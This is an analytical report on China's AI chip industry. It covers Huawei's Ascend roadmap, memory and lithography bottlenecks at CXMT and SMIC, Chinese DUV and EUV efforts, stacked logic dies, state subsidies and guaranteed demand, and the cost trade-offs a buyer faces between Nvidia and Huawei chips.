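Chan and colleagues accept that Chinese chips trail American ones by about two generations. They still expect Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, because demand is shifting towards inference, where customers care most about the cost per token (the small unit of text that a model reads or writes). They estimate that Chinese chips cost 30 to 60 percent less to buy, house and power than the Nvidia chips available in China, and that the best of them match Nvidia's A100 and H20 on cost per token. The Chinese model developers MiniMax and Zhipu told the bank they were willing to use domestic chips if the cost per token was competitive.

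The comparison leaves out Nvidia's newest systems, because Chinese companies can't readily buy them. In Morgan Stanley's model, even the older H200 produces about four times as many tokens a second as Huawei's 950PR and costs 3.5 times as much. The newer GB300 produces up to 50 times as many tokens per watt as the H200, according to Nvidia figures that Chan and colleagues quote. Chinese chips would find it much harder to compete in an open market, and the 86 percent forecast is explicitly based on the assumption that export controls will last. Morgan Stanley also discloses that it does business with companies it covers, which gives it a possible reason to be generous to them.

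The price advantage may already be shrinking. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, citing scarce components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

Low prices also don't help if Chinese factories can't make enough chips. Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that they could make enough logic dies. They estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they expected new factories for Huawei to add more capacity. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM.

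Morgan Stanley's yield figures support that argument even though the yields are poor. Chan and colleagues assume that a wafer holds 116 dies for the 950PR and that 30 percent of them work. Each chip needs two dies, so a wafer makes about 17 chips. To make the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026, Huawei would need only about 5,000 wafers a month, less than a tenth of the capacity that Patel and colleagues estimate.

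SMIC's real capacity is uncertain, though. Morgan Stanley's forecast, cited in index.vn, is that China will process only 20,000 wafers a month in total in 2027, even counting less advanced 12 nm production. Chan and colleagues also expected a shortage of foundry capacity to limit Cambricon's sales in 2026. Huawei's 5,000 wafers would also fit within Morgan Stanley's lower estimate, but would leave much less room for its competitors or for a several-fold expansion.

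### Huawei's new schedule and DeepSeek's order

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, has said that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This is easy to believe because Nvidia is almost absent from the Chinese market, but for the same reason it is weak evidence that Ascend chips are competitive.

The new schedule that AsiaOne reported, with the Ascend 960DT due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, provides more evidence. The 960DT will move 9.6 terabytes a second between memory and logic, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is a fifth more than Nvidia's B300. The 960PR's FP4 speed will be double what observers had expected, according to Shilov's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026).

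The early launch of the 960DT barely changes the slower estimates, because memory limits how many Huawei can make. The 960DT has 288 gigabytes, twice the 144 gigabytes that CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026) gives for the 950DT. With the same supply of HBM, Huawei could make half as many 960DTs as 950DTs. Together, the 960DTs would have about 20 percent more bandwidth than the 950DTs but no more arithmetic speed.

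The 960PR could make a bigger difference. If it uses cheaper memory, as the 950PR apparently does, the HBM shortage won't limit its production. Suppose Huawei made 750,000 of them in 2028, the same number of 950PRs that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026. At about one H100-equivalent each, they would raise Huawei's 2028 output roughly three-quarters above Epoch AI's baseline. Huawei would still produce only about 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

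Large orders are better evidence of competitiveness than launch dates, and Huawei has at least one. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, The Straits Times reported. They would provide about as much computing power as 80,000 H100s, less than a third of what xAI's Colossus had at the end of 2025. According to the Chinese technology news report *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (快科技, 2026), DeepSeek will use the chips to run its models and has no plans to train on them, although Huawei designed the 950DT with training in mind.

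Huawei may need more than a year to deliver the 160,000 950DT chips in DeepSeek's order. Shortages of memory and other parts limit production of the 950DT to a few hundred thousand in 2026, and other customers want them too. At 144 gigabytes per chip, DeepSeek's order would need 23 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to supply 240,000 950DTs in 2026, but it assumes that each carries only 96 gigabytes. At 144 gigabytes each, the same memory would be enough only for DeepSeek's order.

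Shortages also led Huawei to shelve a global launch in September. It had been exploring sales in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt but couldn't keep up with demand at home, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Chinese customers want Ascend chips, at least while they can't buy Nvidia's. But Huawei has a year-long queue, so it is not yet meeting the country's needs, whatever its market share.

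### Can larger clusters make up for weaker chips?

Huawei's main answer to its slower chips is to connect more of them, an approach that Xu compares to a "group army", according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026). Large models don't fit on one chip, so engineers already split them across many chips, which exchange results at every step. If the connections are fast enough, customers can judge the system as a whole rather than by the speed of each chip. Huawei's new 960 system links up to 4,096 chips and reaches 16 exaflops (16 billion billion calculations a second) in FP4, according to DoNews' *华为发布全球首个采用NPO的超节点*. About 1,200 Nvidia B300s would have the same theoretical speed.

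Much of Huawei's recent progress has been in those connections. In the 950 system, a signal takes 200 nanoseconds to travel from one point in the network to the next, compared with 2,000 nanoseconds in a conventional network. The 960 system adds near-packaged optics, in which the parts that turn electrical signals into light sit right beside the processors. Huawei says that 5,500 of these parts replace 48,000 conventional ones, save more than 550 kilowatts and double the time the system runs without a fault. Reliability matters in training because one broken link can halt thousands of chips.

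Huawei also says it can join these systems into clusters of 512,000 or even a million chips. A million chips would be two-thirds of all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. So far, Huawei has delivered more than 1,000 linked systems with the older 910C to over 370 customers, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Systems with the 950 have only begun to ship in volume.

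The main technical objection is that these networks are hierarchical. Unlike Nvidia's racks, they are fast only while the heaviest traffic stays between neighbouring chips. In training, programmers can often keep it there by splitting each layer of the model across a small group of neighbouring chips and sending less frequent updates to the rest. This is harder with models like DeepSeek's R1, which sends each token to 9 of 257 specialised parts, or "experts", because the choice of experts changes from token to token and the chosen ones may be at opposite ends of the system. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much speed Huawei loses in such cases, because it publishes peak figures but few results from real workloads.

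### CANN, CUDA and the training problem

Software determines how much of a chip's rated speed its users get. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, or use tools that others have tuned for it. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, works with PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models. Huawei has also opened CANN's source code so that outsiders can improve it. In a September speech, Huawei's rotating chairman, Wang Tao, said CANN had gone from "usable" to "easy to use". He also said it had 5,270 monthly active developers, which is few for a platform meant to replace CUDA.

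CANN's weaknesses matter less for inference than for training. A finished model repeats the same operations for every user, so a few specialists can tune the software for one popular model and spread the cost over a huge number of requests. DeepSeek has good reason to do that work. CBINEWS reports that DeepSeek will help design Huawei's systems to suit long texts, and that it expects to cut the price of its V4-Pro model sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrive in volume.

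Training is much more demanding. A large run must keep thousands of chips synchronized for weeks, and researchers keep trying new model designs that need new code. DeepSeek tried to train on Ascend chips and failed, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and Patel and colleagues reported that the attempt delayed DeepSeek's next model. That attempt used earlier Ascend chips, so newer hardware and software might do better. But in September 2026, leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still relied largely on Nvidia chips for training, according to The Straits Times. Chan and colleagues include a move into "selected training workloads" only in their bull case, the scenario in which things go unusually well for Chinese chipmakers. Their main forecast could therefore come true even if China still trains its best models on foreign chips.

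### How forecasts made in 2025 turned out

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese chipmakers wanted to triple the country's output of AI chips in 2026. Three new factories would serve Huawei, and SMIC would double its 7 nm capacity (Kumar and Kaur, 2025, *China Seeks to Triple AI Chip Capacity*). Output grew quickly in 2026 but almost certainly didn't triple. TrendForce's forecast of growth above 83 percent and Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei went from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million both suggest that it roughly doubled. Measured in computing power, Huawei's output grew by a factor of 1.7 at most, because the 950 is weaker than the 910C that dominated its production in 2025. The factories may still have expanded as planned, since a memory shortage would keep extra logic dies from becoming finished chips.

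Patel and colleagues were too pessimistic about Huawei's output. They predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than 1 million Ascends in 2026, and fewer than in 2025. Their estimate for Chinese HBM was closer and, if anything, too high. They expected enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each, while Epoch AI's figure is 240,000 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each. Smuggled HBM added some chips, but the larger surprise was the 950PR, which uses cheaper memory that Patel and colleagues had considered unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference. Huawei used that memory in half of its chips for 2026.

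At least one forecast of market share also looks too low. In December 2025, Morgan Stanley expected China's self-sufficiency rate to rise to 50 percent, according to Wallstreetcn's *Where are the opportunities for AI GPUs in China?* (2025), which gave the figure alongside the bank's revenue forecasts for 2026 and 2027. TrendForce's figures for 2026 are far higher, even allowing for differences in what the two firms count. Chinese companies gained that share despite making fewer chips than the Financial Times had reported they planned, because American export controls and pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese chips had kept most of Nvidia's chips out of the country.

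## Memory, lithography and chip stacking: what sets the date

Chinese suppliers can replace Nvidia's chips only as fast as the scarcest part of their supply chain allows. In late 2026 that part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), though this shortage could also be the first to ease, in 2027 or 2028. SMIC can probably make enough logic dies for the next two years, but logic dies could become the tighter limit by 2030. Chinese-made lithography machines are unlikely to add much advanced capacity before the 2030s. Huawei hopes to make up for that by stacking logic dies, but it won't do this in its AI chips until 2030.

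### CXMT's first HBM3E

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has begun producing small quantities of HBM3E, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026). HBM3E brings in most of the world's HBM revenue. Two months later, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), citing two people familiar with the plans, reported that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E works, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix, the market leader. It also reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production by the end of the year.

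In tests, CXMT's memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, the previous generation. Samsung was already expanding sales of HBM4 in July, so CXMT is one generation behind by product name and about two by performance. This helps explain why Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind while Futurum puts it one behind.

Low yields are common in early HBM production because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If a factory lost 15 percent of its stacks at each of eight layers, 27 percent would survive, which is about CXMT's reported yield. If it lost 5 percent at each layer, 66 percent would survive. A modest improvement at each layer could therefore more than double CXMT's output without a new factory.

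Without that improvement, new factories would help much less than their size suggests. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028. At a 25 percent yield, those wafers would provide only as much usable memory as 36,000 wafers at SK Hynix's yield, even if each wafer held the same amount. CXMT also has a commercial reason to expand HBM production slowly. Ordinary DRAM is scarce and CXMT is having a record year, so every wafer it uses for HBM costs it sales of a product it already makes well.

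The estimates for 2026 now look too high. Epoch AI expected Chinese HBM to supply 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in 2026. But *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. If those 240,000 chips were delayed until 2027, Huawei would lose about a seventh of its estimated computing power for 2026. Huawei ships chips with own-brand HBM but hasn't named the manufacturer. The memory could be Chinese, smuggled or left over from Huawei's stockpile, so sales of the 950DT alone don't show that CXMT has succeeded in making HBM in volume.

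Less is known about XMC, the smaller Chinese supplier, but Downing's finding applies to it too.

CXMT still has to get its HBM through customers' tests, raise its yield and produce in volume. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gave 2027 as a possible date for mass production. ("Risk production" means making chips before the process is fully proven.) Mass production in 2027 seems possible, though the memory would be expensive at current yields, and one of Reuters' sources expected it to cost more than foreign HBM3E.

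Huawei is counting on faster progress. Its Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should move 14.4 terabytes a second between memory and logic, 3.6 times as much as the 950DT. Epoch AI infers that Huawei expects its suppliers to have memory between HBM3E and HBM4 by then. To supply it, CXMT would have to improve its product by more than a generation in two years while raising its yield.

More factories would help mainly towards the end of the decade. In August, Leong (2026, *China's CXMT Eyes Second Beijing Fab To Fight Memory Shortage*) reported that CXMT was in early talks to fund a second large DRAM factory in Beijing. A plant at that stage is unlikely to produce much before 2029, and only part of its output would be HBM.

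### How SMIC makes 7 nm chips without EUV

SMIC makes 7 nm chips on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by multipatterning, which can be done in two ways. Chipmakers can split the pattern between several exposures, printing every second line and then the lines in between. If the second exposure lands a few nanometres off, the gaps are uneven and neighbouring lines may touch. Chipmakers can also print one line, coat its sides with a thin film and remove the original line, which leaves two narrower ones. Repeating the process makes four. With this method, the spacing doesn't depend on aligning a second exposure, but the lines are all straight and parallel, so the factory needs more exposures to cut them into a working circuit.

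Both methods use up machine time and reduce yield. A layer that needs four exposures keeps a lithography machine busy four times as long, so the same machines produce fewer wafers. Each extra step can also damage the wafer. If each extra exposure ruined 1 percent of the dies, 30 extra exposures would ruin 26 percent.

SMIC's best current process, N+3, fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre. Its next, N+4, should fit about 137 million and will probably be used in the Ascend 970 in 2028. Epoch AI places both processes in the 5–7 nm class and expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm this decade. DUV could in principle go further, but it would need more exposures per layer, which would raise costs. TSMC plans to bring a 1.6 nm process into production by 2028 and a 1.4 nm process by 2029, which would keep its density about twice SMIC's.

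China will probably have enough wafer capacity through 2028, even on the lowest estimate for 2027, Morgan Stanley's 20,000 wafers a month for the whole country, because memory will limit how many chips Huawei can finish. On the bank's yield assumptions, a wafer produces about 17 Ascend 950s, or nearly nine H100-equivalents. Huawei would need about 10,000 wafers a month to make the 1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Chinese HBM in 2028. Cambricon and the other designers would have to share the remaining 10,000 or so.

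By 2030, logic could be a bigger problem than memory. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. At the same yield, and with dies 20 percent denser, Huawei would need roughly 95,000 to 145,000 wafers a month, more than the 80,000 that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have in 2027. Doubling the yield would halve the number of wafers needed, so SMIC's progress on defects may matter as much as its new factories.

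Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, could eventually add to that capacity, though it has mostly made less advanced chips. It is due to receive some of the first Chinese-made immersion DUV machines, but factories also use such machines for 28 nm chips, so the deliveries don't show that Hua Hong can make 7 nm chips in volume. MERICS found that Chinese chip designers all depend on SMIC, and Hua Hong would give them an alternative if it could make 7 nm chips in volume.

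### Chinese DUV machines on trial

China has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, the type SMIC uses for its 7 nm chips, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). A layer of water between the lens and the wafer lets these machines print finer patterns. The manufacturer, Shanghai Aishengna, is a little-known state-owned company that has absorbed teams from two older Chinese lithography firms, SMEE and Yuliangsheng. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

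DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five machines and that trials in chip factories had begun. The trials are for 28 nm production, which needs only one exposure for most layers.

James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, contrasted the five Chinese machines a year with ASML's 130. But ASML supplies the whole world, and China could do a lot with a few good machines. A machine that exposes 200 wafers an hour, runs 80 percent of the time, and has to expose each 7 nm wafer 40 times could process about 2,900 wafers a month. At that rate, 21 machines could handle the 60,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues attribute to SMIC. These inputs are illustrative, but they suggest that Aishengna's planned output for 2027 would matter a great deal if its machines worked as well as ASML's.

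The Straits Times' source said that the lithography machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that a machine for mass production has to stay fast, reliable and accurate over thousands of wafers. Accuracy matters most at 7 nm, where repeated exposures have to line up, so a machine that works well for 28 nm chips may be useless for 7 nm chips.

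Forecasters therefore expect Chinese machines to become good enough much later than the first deliveries. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to produce immersion DUV machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. Aishengna's five machines on trial don't contradict that forecast, because they are not commercial-scale production, though ChinaTechNews's *Mid-2030s at the earliest* (2026) treated the news as an embarrassment for it. James's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026) gave 2038 as the date for the first viable Chinese machine capable of 7 nm.

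Those dates could prove too pessimistic, since SMIC and CXMT badly want an alternative to ASML and can let Aishengna test in their factories. But Ahn Jin-ho, a lithography specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said that China announced a DUV machine with great fanfare a few years ago and that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

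The new machines might add some 7 nm capacity before they can make 7 nm chips themselves. If twenty machines that can do only 28 nm work took over simpler layers and older products, SMIC could use more of its ASML machines for advanced work.

### What China still buys abroad

Chinese chipmakers still buy many of ASML's less advanced DUV machines. China accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026. Dutch export rules still allow sales of older models that can be used to make 7 nm chips.

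Foreign governments have influence over lithography machines already in China because the machines need spare parts, adjustments and specialist repairs for as long as they run. A ban on new sales would limit only future growth, while a ban on servicing could gradually reduce the capacity SMIC already has. The Straits Times presented Aishengna's machines as protection against both bans. They can serve that purpose without matching ASML's, as long as they keep the factories running.

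Chinese machines also depend on foreign supplies such as photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that factories spread on the wafer before each exposure. According to James, Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for the type that immersion machines use. Even a factory with only Chinese lithography machines could therefore have to stop if it lost its foreign photoresist.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

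In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine in Shenzhen. The team included former ASML engineers working under false names and used parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved, according to StratNews Global. The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028. People close to the project considered 2030 more realistic, according to the copy of the Reuters article on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum. As of August 2026, the prototype had made no chips.

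A working chip would still be years from mass production. ASML shipped its first demonstration EUV machines to research centres in 2006, and researchers used one to make a working test chip in 2008. Chips made in volume with EUV reached the market around 2019, 11 years after that test chip. If China made its first working chip in 2030 and needed as long, it would reach volume production in 2041. If it needed half as long, it would get there in 2035 or 2036. If it also met the official target of a working chip in 2028, the date would move up to 2033 or 2034.

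China could well develop EUV machines faster than ASML did. It knows the technology works, it has hired people who helped build it, and cost matters less to the Chinese government than it did to ASML. But ASML had the world's best suppliers. Glass lenses would absorb EUV light, so ASML's machines use extremely smooth mirrors made by the German company Zeiss. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* identified these optics as a major gap. Parts salvaged from old machines can help build one prototype but won't supply a production line.

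The light source is another weak point. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a 15-watt prototype and said that 90 percent of the components were Chinese and that mass production was three to five years away (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML reached 250 watts, the level it needed for volume production, in 2017. At 15 watts each exposure takes about 17 times as long, so a machine with the Chinese source would process very few wafers, and the source is only one of the parts China would need for such a machine.

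Experts quoted by Jo doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. They suggested that Chinese developers publicise prototypes partly to attract funding, and that Beijing may also want to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. These motives are a reason to give little weight to the dates start-ups announce for their own products, though they don't explain the Shenzhen project, which was secret until Reuters reported it.

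EUV is therefore unlikely to affect the number of Chinese AI chips before about 2033. Even the optimistic forecasts for 2030 are mostly based on SMIC adding more of the kinds of machine it already has.

### LogicFolding

While it lacks EUV, Huawei plans to split each circuit between two logic dies and bond them face to face, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This fits more transistors above each square millimetre of the package without shrinking them. Some signals also travel a short distance up or down instead of a long way across the die, which saves time and power.

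Ordinary HBM stacks connect their layers with solder bumps. These bumps are too large and too far apart to connect the two halves of a logic circuit, which exchange signals constantly. LogicFolding needs hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on the two surfaces directly and allows far more connections. The Chinese company YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for its flash memory, but memory runs cooler than logic and tolerates more defects.

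Huawei is starting with phone processors. It says its 2026 Kirin chip, with part of the circuit folded over two layers, has 54 percent more transistors per unit area than its predecessor, uses 41 percent less power and runs up to 13 percent faster. The first Ascend to use the technique will be the 990, in 2030. Before then, Huawei can improve the process over several generations of phone chips, which it sells in the tens of millions.

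Yield is a major reason for the wait. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, 70 percent of the small Kirin 9020 dies work, but only 12 percent of 800 mm² dies do. Stacking widens the difference. If Huawei bonds two dies without knowing which ones work, the yield of the stack is the square of the yield of a single die, because both have to be good. About half of the Kirin stacks would work, but only 1 to 2 percent of the stacks made from 800 mm² dies would.

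| Die | Single die | Stack of two | Stack of two with half the defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (Kirin 9020) | 70% | 49% | 70% |
| 400 mm² (about the size in the Ascend 950) | 35% | 12% | 35% |
| 800 mm² (near the maximum) | 12% | 1.6% | 12% |

These figures leave out failures in the bonding itself. Huawei could avoid the worst case by folding 400 mm² dies, which would give the same yield as a single 800 mm² die. If SMIC halved its defect density by 2030, about a third of those stacks would work.

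Huawei could also test the dies first and bond only the good ones. 200 dies of 800 mm² each would then give about 12 working stacks instead of one or two. Bonding them this way requires machines that place individual dies very precisely. But according to Epoch AI, LogicFolding depends mainly on machines that bond whole wafers and so can't leave out the bad dies.

Heat is harder to avoid. A phone processor uses perhaps 10 watts, while an AI chip uses hundreds. In a stack, heat from one die has to pass through or around the other, and both dies need power.

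Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process in 2031. Epoch AI notes that such a chip would still be worse than a true 1.4 nm chip in power consumption, yield and cost. Nvidia is also expected to stack logic dies in its Feynman generation in 2028, and it can use much denser dies from TSMC.

A chip with two layers of logic also uses about twice as many dies, so if SMIC's wafers are scarce, LogicFolding can make each Ascend stronger without raising Huawei's total computing power much. LogicFolding would help most if memory became plentiful, SMIC had capacity to spare, and customers wanted fewer, more powerful chips.

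Export controls do little to prevent the first step. According to Epoch AI, they don't cover machines that bond wafers or dies or check the result. The Dutch company Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, got 45 percent of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year. China's Naura introduced its own hybrid bonding machine in March 2026. Controls are tighter on the tools that make vertical connections through the silicon, which Huawei would need for three or more layers and memory makers need for HBM. Even these controls cover etching machines from the American company Lam Research but not those from Japan's Tokyo Electron.

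### When each limit could ease

The dates below are for the first substantial relief, not for catching up with foreign companies.

| Bottleneck | State in late 2026 | Earliest credible relief | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | CXMT's HBM3E yields 20–30 percent; no Chinese company makes HBM in volume | 2027 for the first volume production, 2028 for a large increase | Teardowns find CXMT memory in many Ascend chips, and yields pass 50 percent |
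| Logic die capacity | Probably enough while memory is scarce; estimates range from 20,000 to 80,000 wafers a month for 2027 | 2027–2028, if new factories open on time | Cambricon and other designers get the wafers they want, or Hua Hong ships 7 nm chips in volume |
| Transistor density | 113 million per mm² at SMIC, about half of TSMC's 3 nm process | 2028, but only by about 20 percent | Teardowns find N+4 dies in the Ascend 970 |
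| Chinese immersion DUV machines | First five on trial for 28 nm chips | About 2028 for simpler work, early to mid-2030s for 7 nm | SMIC or CXMT places repeat orders and uses the machines for 7 nm layers |
| Chinese EUV machines | A prototype that has made no chips | 2028–2030 for a test chip, about 2033 for volume production | A chipmaker installs several machines built without salvaged parts |
| Stacked logic in AI chips | Partial two-layer folding in phone chips | 2030 | Huawei ships fully folded phone chips in volume, then samples of a folded Ascend |

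## How subsidies and guaranteed demand drive investment in Chinese chips

Most of these limits will ease only if someone pays for factories and machines years before they earn anything. The Chinese government supplies much of that money. It also steers buyers away from foreign chips, so that the new factories will have customers.

### Why chipmakers need customers as well as money

A half-empty chip factory costs as much to build as a full one. For a $10 billion factory that can process 20,000 wafers a month and becomes obsolete after five years, construction would cost about $8,300 per wafer if the factory is full and $16,700 if it is half full. At Morgan Stanley's assumed yield of 30 percent, a wafer makes about 17 Ascend 950s, so construction would add $480 to the cost of each chip in the full factory and $960 in the half-empty one. Doubling the full factory's yield would reduce its construction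 cost per chip to $240.

Yield also depends on orders. Engineers raise it by working out why dies failed and adjusting the process, and they learn faster when the foundry processes more wafers. A foundry with few customers therefore improves its yield slowly, which keeps its chips expensive and makes it hard to win more customers.

Software also improves with use. Each company that moves to CANN, Huawei's programming platform, finds bugs and writes code that can help the next one. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (2026) models a home firm and a foreign firm whose products become more valuable as more people use them. The strength of this effect is *b*. If the rival's output stays the same, a change that would otherwise add one unit to a firm's sales adds 1/(1−*b*) units, or two units when *b* = 0.5. In this model, the home government's best research subsidy is always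 above zero and grows with *b*. The model is static, so it doesn't cover the slower process of learning from experience.

State funding did little for Chinese AI chips while they had few customers. The state had invested in the chip industry through a national fund since 2014, but Nvidia still had at least 90 percent of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, according to Kyle Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to the US Congress in April.

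### The chip fund and other subsidies

The national fund, often called the Big Fund, gets its money from the finance ministry, state-owned banks and city governments. It has raised about $95 billion in three rounds, according to Harwit's *PRC Industrial Policy in the U.S.-China Semiconductor Chip Competition* (2025). The third round, in May 2024, brought in $48 billion, about as much as the first two together.

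Harwit cites a 2022 report that found $2.3 billion of investment, much of it from the government, had gone to Chinese projects that never made a chip. Six large chipmaking projects failed between 2019 and 2022. The $2.3 billion is small next to the Big Fund, but it excludes money that went to factories whose chips were too poor or too expensive to sell.

Stock listings bring in private money. Cambricon has traded in Shanghai since 2020, and Moore Threads, another AI chip designer, listed there in December 2025. Investors pay more for shares in such companies when they expect the state to keep Nvidia out of the market, so protection can help the companies raise capital even before it increases their sales.

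Local governments also subsidise electricity for users of Chinese chips. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the subsidies cut the bills of some of the largest data centres by up to half. Technology companies had complained to regulators that Chinese chips cost more to run, according to Trivium China's *How China’s AI infrastructure push supports its drive for tech self-sufficiency*.

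These power subsidies are worth much less than the price gap. If an Ascend chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts around the clock, they would use about $660 of electricity a year in Inner Mongolia, where renewable power costs about $0.05 per kilowatt-hour. A subsidy that halved this bill would save roughly $1,600 over five years. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have to cut the $20,000 price of an Ascend 950DT by about $14,000 to match Nvidia's B300 on arithmetic per dollar. The subsidy would cover about a ninth of that cut, and the Ascend also needs more electricity than the B300 for the same work.

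### How Beijing guarantees demand

Beijing began by replacing foreign products in offices and telephone networks. In 2022 the agency that supervises state-owned companies told them, in Document 79, to replace the foreign software in their IT systems by 2027. In early 2024 the industry ministry ordered the largest telecom companies to phase out foreign chips by 2027. Purchasing guidelines for government agencies and state-owned companies list eight options for computer processors, with six Chinese options first and Intel and AMD last.

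In November 2025, Reuters reported the most important rule for AI chips, which required new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and regulators would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The rule applies well beyond government buildings because most Chinese data centres take at least some state money. But the government never published it, and Trivium China points out that this lets Beijing quietly make exceptions if Chinese suppliers fall short.

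A larger programme may follow. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. At least 80 percent of the technology would come from Chinese suppliers, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*. State-owned companies such as China Mobile would run most of the centres. Most of the money would come from very long-term government bonds and state investment funds.

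The 2 trillion yuan total and the 80 percent quota come from unnamed sources who described a plan still in progress, according to Nieuws.nl's *China bouwt landelijk netwerk van AI-datacenters* (2026). The government has confirmed the general idea. In April it made a national computing network one of six infrastructure priorities, alongside water and power, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026), which mentions neither the total nor the quota.

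| Measure | Status | Size or reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chip fund, third round | Adopted in May 2024 | $48 billion |
| Document 79 | Adopted in 2022 | Foreign software at state-owned companies, by 2027 |
| Telecom phase-out | Ordered in early 2024 | Foreign chips in the largest networks, by 2027 |
| Chinese AI chips only in state-funded data centres | Unpublished guidance, reported in November 2025 | Most new data centres |
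| Cheaper electricity | Local subsidies, reported in November 2025 | Up to half the bill for some large data centres |
| National computing network | Adopted in April 2026 | No total or quota in China Daily's report |
| Data-centre plan with 80 percent Chinese technology | Draft, reported in June 2026 | 2 trillion yuan over five years |

The drafted plan comes to about $59 billion a year. That is small next to the roughly $725 billion that Meta, Microsoft and the other American technology giants plan to spend on AI in 2026, but it is large for Chinese chipmakers. If half the money went on AI chips and 80 percent of those were Chinese, the plan would pay for about 1.2 million Chinese chips a year at $20,000 each, or four-fifths of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Private companies would add to that demand. Alibaba alone plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three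 years.

Huawei already has a year-long queue, so it couldn't fill such orders today. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, warned that limited chip output could delay the plan, which aims to link the country's data centres by 2028. The plan would mainly affect chipmakers before then, when SMIC, CXMT and their investors decide whether to build factories that will open in 2028 or later.

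### A buyer's choice

Suppose a Chinese AI company can meet its needs with $100 million of Nvidia B300s. On Epoch AI's assumed prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the Ascend 950DT, so the same computing power from Huawei would cost $340 million. Nvidia saves the company $240 million, but Washington may cut off the supply before the chips arrive. Buying from Huawei is the cheaper choice only if

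chance of a cut-off × loss from a cut-off > $240 million.

Part of the loss from a cut-off is the extra $240 million that the company would then have to pay Huawei. This alone can't justify buying from Huawei at the start, because the company would pay the extra for certain instead of only if it were cut off. Buying from Huawei at the start makes sense only if a cut-off would also do other damage, such as delaying a new model by months.

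| Chance of a cut-off | Total loss needed | Damage needed beyond the higher price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.4 billion | $2.16 billion |
| 25% | $960 million | $720 million |
| 50% | $480 million | $240 million |
| 75% | $320 million | $80 million |

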